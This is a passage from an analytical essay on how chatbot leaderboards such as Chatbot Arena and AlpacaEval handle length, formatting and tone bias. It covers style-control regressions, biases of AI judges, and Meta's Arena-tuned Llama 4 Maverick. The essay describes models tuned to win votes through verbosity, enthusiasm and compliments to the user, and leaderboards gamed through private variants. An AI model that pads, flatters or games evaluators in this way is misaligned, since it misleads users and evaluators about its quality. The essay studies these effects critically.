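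Emoji had almost no effect on these voters, whereas GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured them in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If releases have been adding emoji, the average Arena voter's preference is an unlikely reason, and an AI judge that favours emoji is a more likely one. This is uncertain because emoji often accompany a cheerful tone, whose effect both versions of the regression estimate separately. The average could also be near zero because some voters like emoji and others dislike them.

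Adding tone and emoji to the controls lowered the rankings of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of the more subdued Claude 3.7. Under the original style control, a model's rank could therefore still partly reflect its enthusiasm. The new controls do not measure other habits, such as sounding confident or agreeing with the user.

### Similar preferences on another site

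Arena's visitors come to the site to compare models, and their tastes might be unusual. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, covers people who use models for their own purposes in the company's chat application. The application occasionally asks a user to compare the current model's reply with one from a hidden second model. About 60% of participants had made three or fewer comparisons, and most requests were conversational.

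These users also preferred longer answers. A model won 20% of comparisons when its answer was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival's and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The two figures don't add to 100% because users could declare a tie. The rates are not adjusted for model quality, so the gap may partly reflect better models writing more.

Scale AI's regression controls for the difference in tokens, the difference in the number of markdown elements and the difference in loading time. Users preferred longer, more formatted and slower answers. The company suspects that people took a wait as a sign of careful thought. These ranks are from September 2025:

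| Model | No controls | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

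The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when the regression controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 gained four places when it controlled for markdown, because o3's API often returned text without markdown and Scale AI displayed that text unchanged. A difference in formatting between two releases can therefore come from an API setting as well as from training.

Scale AI also published controlled scores, which are better than ranks for comparing a model with its successor. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1,093.6, compared with 1,065.8 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4. On the Elo scale, a lead of about 28 points means the newer model would win 54% of the time if length, formatting and loading time were equal. GPT-5 Chat led the older GPT-4.1 by 44 points, which implies a 56% win rate. The confidence intervals don't overlap in either case, so the measured features can't explain the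 remaining leads. However, the gap in rank between the two Opus models shrank from four places to one.

### How far style predicts individual votes

LMArena released 140,000 of its comparisons in July 2025, with token and markdown counts for each answer. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style weights had been fairly stable over time. The length weight had also changed little, from 0.249 in LMSYS's August 2024 regression to 0.238 in the April 2025 regression that included tone, although the two used different controls. These weights give no sign that voters had tired of long answers.

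Liu (2026) used the released data to test how well style alone predicts votes. The model used 11 features, including word count, bold text, bullet points, reading level and a score for flattery. Given one winning and one losing case at random, it ranked the winning case higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest predictor. More bullet points slightly lowered the chance of winning, and flattery had no significant effect.

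Stronger models may write more, so Liu also examined pairs of models whose overall win rates differed by no more than five percentage points. For these pairs, the prediction rate fell to 58.5% and the weight of word count fell by 76%, while paragraph structure and bullet points became relatively more important. Much of the apparent effect of length in the full data therefore came from matches between strong, wordy models and weak, brief ones. Style control partly avoids this problem by estimating each model's strength and the weight of length together.

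Style predicted the winner in 58.5% of votes between evenly matched models. That leaves most of these votes unexplained, so Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner in such cases is too strong. Liu also points out that the models' identities predicted only 53%, but knowing which model wrote an answer could hardly have helped, because Liu had chosen pairs with almost equal win rates.

### Differences between voters

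Style control gives length a single weight for all voters. If half of them like long answers and half like short ones, that weight could be near zero, and the adjustment would be wrong for everyone. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) examined how far individual users agree with the overall ranking. It computed a separate model ranking for each of the 115 people who had voted in at least 25 comparisons in an early Chatbot Arena dataset of 13,383 users and 20 models.

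Using the Bradley–Terry model, Gârbacea and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.04 between a person's ranking of chatbots and the overall ranking, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. With Elo ratings, which update a chatbot's score after each vote, the average was 0.43. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most individuals.

Sampling error probably explains much of this disagreement. The average user submitted 59 different prompts, so each of the 20 models appeared about six times per person. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so even users with identical tastes would produce quite different rankings. The Bradley–Terry and Elo results also differ widely despite using the same votes, which suggests that the method matters a great deal with samples this small.

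The study is a reason to be cautious about treating a population average as everyone's taste. But it doesn't estimate how much each person likes length or formatting, so it can't show whether style control adjusts too much for some voters and too little for others. Finding out would require many more votes per person, or an experiment in which the same people compare long and short versions of the same answers.

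According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on search differently from votes on ordinary chat. It made the standard Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference. Someone looking for a sourced fact may have less patience for a long reply than someone asking for advice.

### Style control in 2026

Arena now publishes the full history of its rankings as a dataset. It provides its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, and the style-controlled version appears to be the default for text. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the site's top ten but missing from the dataset. The maintainer treated this as a failed update and added the model.

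In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression for these four leaderboards. It had begun turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through, and votes from those chats favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. The new terms absorb both effects, just as the style terms absorb the effect of length.

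LMArena's 2025 data showed an earlier case of the advantage for models from the same company. After a vote, the site passed the winning answer to the next pair of models as context. LMArena found that Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, but less so when the earlier answer had come from another Gemini model. Including the later rounds lowered Gemini's style-controlled scores and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Controlling for length and markdown therefore doesn't remove every advantage that comes from the conditions of a vote.

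Anyone can repeat the comparison of successive releases using Arena scores, because the leaderboard is available with and without style control. The gap between two releases on each version is more useful than their individual scores, because Arena sets the scale by assigning one reference model a fixed score. If a new release led its predecessor by 40 points without style control and 10 points with it, about 30 points of the lead were associated with differences in length and formatting.

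Scores near the top of the current rankings are close enough for small differences in style to matter. In Arena's list of the best text models for their price, Claude Fable 5 has 1,506 points, Claude Opus 4.6 has 1,505, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 has 1,500 and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 1,493. If the 2024 length effect of 43 points per standard deviation still holds, a difference in length of less than a third of a standard deviation would move a score by 13 points, the full range among these four models.

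## Whether style-adjusted rankings track quality

When a model loses part of its lead under style control, some of its wins came from answers that were longer or more formatted than the other model's. Voters may have chosen those answers because they like length, or because the extra text contained something they needed. The adjustment is the same either way, so it can remove too much or too little of the lead.

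### Needed steps and padding in the same regression

Suppose two models each compete against the same rival. On half of the prompts, each model's answers are as long as the rival's and win 50% of votes. On the other half, they are 100 words longer and win 65%. The first model uses the extra words for a step that the rival left out, such as backing up files before reinstalling an operating system, while the second restates the question and summarizes its own answer. Careful readers would still choose the first model's longer answers 65% of the time, but would choose the second model's only 40% of the time.

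| | Adds a needed step | Adds padding |
|---|---|---|
| Votes won at equal length | 50% | 50% |
| Votes won when 100 words longer | 65% | 65% |
| Raw win rate | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Length-adjusted win rate | 50% | 50% |
| Win rate among careful readers | 57.5% | 45% |

The regression uses only votes and lengths, which are identical for the two models, so it gives both an adjusted rate of 50%. For the first model, the raw rate is right, and the adjustment removes a real advantage of 7.5 points. For the second, the adjustment removes a false advantage but leaves the model 5 points too high, because it treats harmful padding as neutral.

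With padding, length is a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects length, which affects the vote. An analyst has good reason to remove the influence of length in this case. A needed step is instead a confounder, because it both lengthens the answer and wins the vote, which can make length appear to win votes. The regression has no variable for the step, so the step's effect ends up in the weight for length.

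Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, while LMSYS treats it as a confounder and adds that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. An analyst can't determine from either label how much of the extra text was useful.

Real models show the same contrast. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, Mammoth wrote two to three times as many tokens as DatologyAI's concise model, but didn't use them to reason through the problem. Mammoth was less accurate than the concise model on every group of tasks, by 2.6 to 54.9 percentage points. Qwen3.5's worked reasoning did help on some tasks. Token counts alone would not distinguish that reasoning from Mammoth's extra text.

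The quality of a shorter answer also depends on how it was shortened. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) shortened answers by making models more likely to stop as an answer grew, while checking that the answer was structurally complete. These answers scored 8.04 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.42 for the unmodified models. Answers cut off at the same length scored 6.46.

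When LMSYS introduced style control, it called its analysis "still observational" and warned that length may go along with substantive quality in ways the regression doesn't capture. Its example was a worked explanation of a reasoning question, which could make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials on the effects of length, markdown and other features.

In such a trial, the site would randomly show some voters a long version of an answer and others a short one. The question and the model would be the same for both groups, so any difference in votes would have to come from the edit. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a small, similar experiment outside the Arena, asking people to compare answers rewritten to exaggerate one feature. Even a randomized trial would measure only the effect of a particular edit, because shortening an answer requires choosing what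 to remove.

### Appeal that the regression does not measure

A style adjustment removes too little of style's effect when a model wins votes through a stylistic feature missing from the regression. Under style control, a model trained to sound warmer or more certain keeps any votes its tone wins, except to the extent that tone correlates with length or formatting.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested how much tone affects an AI judge's verdicts. They took a tuned Llama model's answers to Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, and altered them in four ways. A language model made three of the changes, under instructions to keep every factual claim. The researchers made the fourth, which was to get one important fact wrong in each answer. GPT-4o mini then judged the altered answers.

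| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A length term could offset much of the loss from compression but little of the loss from sarcasm. The comparison between sarcasm and factual error isn't entirely even, because the sarcastic rewrite affected whole answers and the error affected only one claim. Released chat models also differ much less in tone than the sarcastic and original answers do. Still, a judge that penalizes an unpleasant tone far more than an important error will reward a developer for improving tone before accuracy.

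Features of style also change together. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, asked three models to adopt one of 12 styles and had one of the three, Qwen3-8B, compare all the results with neutral answers. When models were asked to be concise, Qwen3-8B judged their answers more expert than the neutral ones only 25.6% of the time and more helpful only 23.2% of the time. Asking for efficient answers also shortened them, but they were judged more expert 37.8% of the time and more helpful 33.8% of the time. Requests for an expert style usually made answers longer. A regression that controls for length will therefore attribute some of the effect of sounding expert to length and leave the rest in the model's score.

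When Cho and colleagues asked Llama 3 only to be concise, its answers seemed more concise than neutral ones 81.2% of the time and more expert 28.1% of the time. When they asked it to be both concise and expert, its answers seemed more expert 70.9% of the time but no longer seemed more concise, at 48.2%. Length-controlled scores estimate how a model would do if its answers had a different length but were otherwise equally good, and models may be unable to write such answers on request.

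### The circular test against Chatbot Arena

The main evidence that length control improves AlpacaEval is that it brings the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. But Arena's voters also favour longer answers, and the comparison used their unadjusted votes. A perfect correction for length could therefore make the two rankings agree less.

Suppose an ideal judge gives extra length a weight of 0, Arena voters give it 1 and an AI judge gives it 3. Subtracting 3 from the AI judge's weight would make it match the ideal judge's, while subtracting 2 would make it match the voters'. A researcher who chose the correction that agreed best with Arena would subtract 2 and leave the voters' bias toward length in place.

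The rise in rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 suggests that the AI judge favored longer answers more than Arena's voters did, and that the correction brought its rankings closer to theirs. This is useful if the aim is a cheap substitute for Arena votes. But Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and say that its voters may give more weight to surface features than to factual accuracy. Comparing AlpacaEval with Arena's style-controlled ranking would remove some of the shared bias. However, both regressions could wrongly penalize the same useful detail, and the two rankings would then agree on a mistake.

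Feuer and colleagues compared two preference benchmarks with two collections of questions that have known answers, LiveBench and HELM, using eight leading models.

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

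Benchmarks agree better with others of the same kind. But with only eight models, the 95% interval around the 0.68 correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.94, so the result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. In the table, human votes also tracked the known-answer tests somewhat better than the AI judge did.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Instead of estimating what would happen at equal length, researchers can compare answers that already have similar lengths. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, began by splitting the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

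perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and a lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues estimate it with conditional entropy, a measure of how much information the text carries given the prompt.

In tests that changed one factor at a time, the AI judge usually preferred a GPT-4 answer to the same answer pasted three times, which was longer but added no information. It also preferred the original to answers filled with broad, unrelated detail. When prompts asked for more or less detail, the more detailed answers won more often. So this judge doesn't reward length alone, and padding has to look informative to win. However, information mass is measured by entropy, which doesn't reflect whether information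 is true or useful, so a paragraph of invented facts could score high.

For the matched comparison, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's instructions in five length ranges, the shortest under 200 words and the longest 800 to 1,000. They compared each model's answer with the reference answer in the same range. Twenty-five people from the technology industry judged both these pairs and the usual pairs of unequal length. The "enhanced" prompt below asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

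| Model and prompt | Human win rate, usual pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Human win rate, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 |
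| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.6 | 40.6 | 43.2 |

Hu and colleagues criticize the length-controlled rate because it differs from the human verdicts on the usual pairs, by 7 to 24 points for GPT-4 Turbo. This is partly unfair, since the rate is meant to estimate results at equal length. The human verdicts at matched lengths, in the last column, are a better test. Compared with them, the regression scores the concise answers 5.6 to 22.5 points too high and the longer ones 1.5 to 9.5 points too low, which is the pattern over-adjustment would produce. For GPT-4 Turbo's enhanced answers, the regression removes the whole lead, but people still preferred those answers 58.9% of the time at matched lengths.

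The matched comparison may make some long answers look better in the last column than they should, because a model told to write 900 words may pad its reference answer, making it easier to beat. Against AlpacaEval's usual baseline, the references of 800 to 1,000 words won 67% of the time, compared with 71% for those of 600 to 800 words.

The large errors for concise answers may also come from a lack of suitable data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check positivity, which here means that the data include comparisons at the lengths for which the regression makes predictions. If all of a model's answers are much shorter than the baseline's, the estimate for equal length is an extrapolation. The paper suggests filling the gap by asking such models for longer or shorter answers.

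Hu and colleagues also used matched lengths to examine preference training. They compared three sizes of Tülu 2, an open chat model, before and after DPO, which made the answers 39% to 45% longer.

| Model size | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain at matched lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion parameters | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion parameters | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

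At matched lengths, 68% to 84% of DPO's win-rate gain remained, measured in percentage points. But starting win rates were also higher at matched lengths, and a point is easier to gain at 8% than at 4%. In log odds, the scale used by the regressions, only 53% to 67% of the gain remained. By either measure, length explains part of the apparent improvement and other factors explain at least half. Because the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, the rest could be better content or a style that this model rates highly.

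### Preference training and measured knowledge

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to check AI judges' preferences against questions with known answers. It combines 19 tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 items. They used it to compare three 8-billion-parameter Llama models, each before and after DPO. The last column gives the score from Arena-Hard's AI judge.

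| Training | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

Each time, the judge's score rose and the knowledge score fell by one to two points. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. The Magpie model's judge score more than doubled while its knowledge score fell by 1.8 points, much as we would expect from overoptimization. But its safety score also rose by five points, so the training brought some real gains.

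Feuer and colleagues conclude that AI judges' preferences don't correlate with safety, knowledge or instruction following. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that a judge's score can rise a lot with little or no gain in knowledge. The models were small, and all three DPO runs used the same preference data. The Arena-Hard scores weren't adjusted for style, so the experiment can't show whether adjusted scores would have risen less.

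In another test, the judge rated each answer overall and on five criteria. Across a panel of four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. A judge's general impression could have influenced its style rating, so the style correlation doesn't prove that style determined the verdict. The altered answers are better evidence because the researchers controlled what changed in them.

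### Factual errors and short answers

An earlier experiment, *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), compared human and AI judges. It used 12 versions of the answers to 40 general questions, varying their length, factual accuracy and quality of English. One answer about stress, written to contain major errors, recommended ten cups of coffee a day. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with master's degrees, GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model. The table shows Elo ratings for four of the versions.

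| Version | Words | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 | 1,320 |
| Correct but short | 50 | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 | 1,052 |
| Several minor errors | 100 | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,206 | 1,182 |
| Several major errors | 100 | 1,025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, by a margin that implies a 58% win rate. Both AI judges preferred long answers with errors to short correct ones only when the errors were minor. The experts rated short correct answers well above long ones with major errors and about level with long ones with minor errors. They judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less precise.

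A length adjustment would correct part of this. Across the six pairs of long and short versions, crowd workers rated the longer one about 93 points higher on average. Adding those points to the short correct answers would lift them above the long answers with major errors. But the adjusted crowd ranking would still be only weakly sensitive to accuracy, because the adjustment doesn't change whether voters check facts. At equal length, the crowd's ratings imply that a correct answer beats one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for experts and 97% for GPT-4.

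Some of the preference for longer answers was reasonable, since a 50-word answer may omit useful advice. Wu and Aji suggest asking judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Separate ratings made GPT-4 better at penalizing factual errors but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments.

### Longer answers from uncertain models

A model may also write more when it doesn't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation. They gave 14 models questions from five datasets and told them to be as concise as possible. Every correct answer was at most three tokens long, and they counted any longer response as verbose. The extra text repeated the question, listed several possible answers, was vague, or added needless detail or formatting.

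Every model gave some verbose responses on every dataset. On average, 74% of the responses from a small Mistral model were verbose, compared with 14% for Llama 3 70B. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, concise responses contained 27.61 percentage points more of the correct answer's words than verbose ones did, even though longer responses have more chances to include those words. Verbose responses also came with greater uncertainty on all five datasets.

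The gap doesn't show that extra words caused the errors, because concise and verbose responses came from different questions. Difficulty is a likely confounder, since hard questions could make a model both uncertain and wrong. If a model writes its longest answers where it is most often wrong, its errors will offset some of the votes it gains from length. The regression behind a style-adjusted ranking could then underestimate how much judges like length and adjust for it too little. AlpacaEval's term for the difficulty of each instruction reduces this problem but may not capture questions that are hard for one model in particular.

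### Fuller answers and factual recall

If longer answers usually contained more correct information, wordier models should do better when asked for everything they know. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked 20 models to list all the facts they knew about various subjects from Wikipedia. Another model checked the lists against Wikipedia articles and web pages. Precision is the share of a model's statements that the sources support, and recall is the share of the reference facts that its list covers. F1 combines them and is high only when both are:

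F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Models that listed more facts didn't have significantly higher F1 scores (r = 0.20, p = 0.39). The main text gives a weaker correlation of 0.06. With 20 models, a 95% interval around 0.20 runs from about −0.27 to 0.59, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The study also counts separate factual statements, so it doesn't measure the introductions, summaries and repetition that lengthen ordinary prose.

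F1 rose across nine OpenAI models, from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, mostly because recall increased. Precision stayed between 75% and 88%. F1 dropped twice along the way, to 0.165 for GPT-5 and 0.234 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of the nine, at 87.7%, but covered only 13.5% of the reference facts. For a reader who wants a full account, the extra facts from GPT-5.5 are an improvement, and a length adjustment could wrongly discount them.

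Experiments from an earlier version of the study, run between March and May 2026, varied how many facts the prompt asked for. GPT-5.4's F1 rose from 0.391 with the smallest request to 0.489 with a larger one, then levelled off. Llama 4 Scout's peaked at 0.288 and fell to 0.132 with the largest request, probably because the model began to invent facts. Style control applies a single weight to length, so it can't distinguish a model that adds useful content when asked to write more from one that adds errors.

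### Accuracy under a word limit

Limiting answer length is a direct test of whether extra text helps. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of these problems. Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without a length limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 words for reading comprehension.

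| | No limit | Brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of large models | 40.2% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy of small models | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| Median length of large models' answers | 197 tokens | 78 tokens |

The large models gained 26.3 points while writing 60% less, and they overtook the small models on the mathematics and science problems. Hakim concludes that writing at length had caused the large models to make errors. He suggests preference training as a plausible origin of the long answers, though the experiment didn't test this.

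The size of the gain is misleading because Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly. Some of those failures probably happened by chance because of the exact wording, and almost any new prompt would have fixed some of them. A fairer test would apply the limit to all 1,485 problems and include a reworded prompt with no limit. Hakim also calls the reduction in the gap between large and small models an upper bound, because the large models in the experiment had been unusually prone to overthinking.

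Brevity didn't always help. On reading comprehension, the small models' lead grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Prompts that allowed only a final answer lowered accuracy for both groups. These results fit the numerical example above, in which some extra text was useful and some was not. They also mean that a model can lose accuracy by writing too much. Even a length-adjusted score would be too generous to such a model, because it treats padding as harmless.

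### What a lead before and after adjustment can show

GPT-4o kept its lead over the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo under style control, so length and markdown are unlikely to explain that lead, provided the regression estimated their weights reasonably well. This is evidence against one form of overoptimization, but it doesn't establish that quality improved. The newer model may have given better answers, or it may have won votes through confidence, warmth or agreement with the user.

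When adjusting for style shrinks a model's lead, the raw lead is correct if the added length and formatting justified all the votes they attracted, and the adjusted lead is correct if they justified none. If they justified only some of those votes, the real lead is between the two figures. It could also be smaller than both, because padding may make answers worse and unmeasured features may have attracted votes too. The adjusted score is therefore not a safe minimum estimate of improvement.

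On hard prompts, GPT-4o mini ranked above the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo without style control and below it with style control, so its raw lead depended on longer or more formatted answers. This reversal is better evidence of exploitation than a lead that only shrinks, but a model that wins by including needed steps could also fall behind after adjustment. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to cut the extra text and check whether careful readers miss it or accuracy falls.

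## Model versions tuned for Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Meta released an open model, Llama 4 Maverick, and advertised it with a Chatbot Arena score from a different version. The announcement attributed the score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version", which ranked second on the site behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, at first took this for the released model's rank and then added a correction. Outsiders could then compare votes on two versions of the model, only one of which Meta had tuned to please people in conversation.

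### Second place and 32nd place

LMArena soon added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of the leaderboard from 12 June, lists one Llama 4 model in 48th place after 13,750 votes. This is presumably the released Maverick, and newer models had probably pushed it down since April.

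| Version | Score | Rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental, April 2025 | 1,417 | 2 | 5 |
| Released, June 2025 | 1,287 | 48 | 37 |

If the two scores are comparable, a 130-point lead means the experimental version would win about 68% of votes against the released one. The scores come from different months, but a score of 1,417 would still have tied for third place in June.

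The two versions presumably share most of their training, so comparing them is a fairly good natural experiment. But Meta hasn't published what it changed, and the tuning may not be the only difference. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed early reports of uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. Faulty set-up could have lowered the released version's score in April, but it probably doesn't explain why that version ranked 48th two months later.

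The released Maverick's low rank on Chatbot Arena doesn't mean it was a poor model. The Decoder notes that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time, and that many scores were close together. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that the released model ranked 15th of 101 models on a capability index when it came out.

### Longer, warmer answers

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.

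Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared the Arena version with the public one trait by trait. Their AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads two answers and decides which shows more of a trait. The measure for each trait is

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance. The researchers set chance at 50%, so κ = 2p − 1, where p is the share of the judge's picks that went to the Arena version. Strength is relevance times κ, which equals the share of all pairs in which the Arena version showed more of the trait minus the share in which the public version did.

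| Trait | Strength in the Arena version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Compliments the user more | 0.92 |

A strength of 0.97 means the Arena version gave the wordier answer in at least 97% of pairs. The measure counts how often the versions differed, not by how much, so a small but consistent difference would also score highly.

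Findeis and colleagues used the same measure to find which traits correlated with winning in general Arena data. More structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confidence 0.10, while admitting uncertainty scored −0.05. These are only correlations, but voters chose the wordier answer only somewhat more often than the shorter one, while the tuned model was wordier almost every time. In Singhal and colleagues' training runs, a slight preference for length likewise led to much longer answers.

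### What style control left in place

Length and markdown don't seem to explain the whole gap between the two Mavericks, because the models remained 32 places apart under style control. The adjustment lowered the experimental version three places, to fifth, and raised the released one 11 places. The Decoder gives the experimental version's style-controlled score as 1,307, which is 110 points below its unadjusted score. Most of that drop must reflect a change in scale that also affected its rivals, because losing 110 points against them would have put it well below fifth.

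Length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. At the 2024 weight of roughly 43 points per standard deviation, the experimental version's answers would have had to average three standard deviations longer than the released version's to gain 130 points.

The remaining advantage could be real, since a version tuned for conversation might explain things more clearly or interpret requests better. But the regression only partly accounts for heavy formatting and omits enthusiasm and compliments, all of which set this version apart. The version did worse when Chen and colleagues also controlled for tone and emoji. Voters were nearly indifferent to emoji, so the emoji were probably a by-product of the tuning.

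Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Patel in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg* that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of the Arena, and that the released version had no such tuning. He added that optimizing too much for such benchmarks "has led us astray", because it had not produced the best product, the most use or the best feedback in the company's assistant, Meta AI.

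Zuckerberg's account describes a proxy reward that rose without a matching rise in the gold reward, but he gave no figures. He also had a motive to play down the leaderboard, because he was answering a question about the released model's low rank. He was describing Meta's experience over the previous year, not a test of the experimental Maverick on Meta AI's users.

### Accounts from Meta and LMArena

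According to AiNews, Meta said the experimental version was "optimized for conversationality". A company spokesperson called it a chat-optimized version Meta had experimented with and said it "also performs well on LM Arena". Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained its models on test sets.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customized models. Meta had also put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. It had not told readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

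In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was customized for human preference, and promised to update its rules.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, since a team can choose a different version for each test without training on the test questions.

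### Choosing the best of many private variants

Meta had many versions to choose from. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 anonymous Meta models on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 anonymous models on the main site between January and March. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

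They suspect the practice was older. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a ChatGPT model replaced it on the 20th, and a new Gemini model took first place back on the 21st. A developer could hardly build a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Each score contains some luck, and the highest one usually had good luck. If N scores vary around the same average with standard deviation σ, the expected best is

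average + c × σ

where c is 0.56 for two variants, 1.87 for 20, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, assuming a normal distribution. Singh and colleagues simulated battles and found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. By the formula above, this implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among the variants' scores.

LMArena objected to an earlier version of the simulation, which had produced a gain of about 100 points. A summary box in the paper still gives that figure, for 10 variants. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, that version simply drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen. LMArena's own simulation used variants of equal quality, so their scores could differ only by luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

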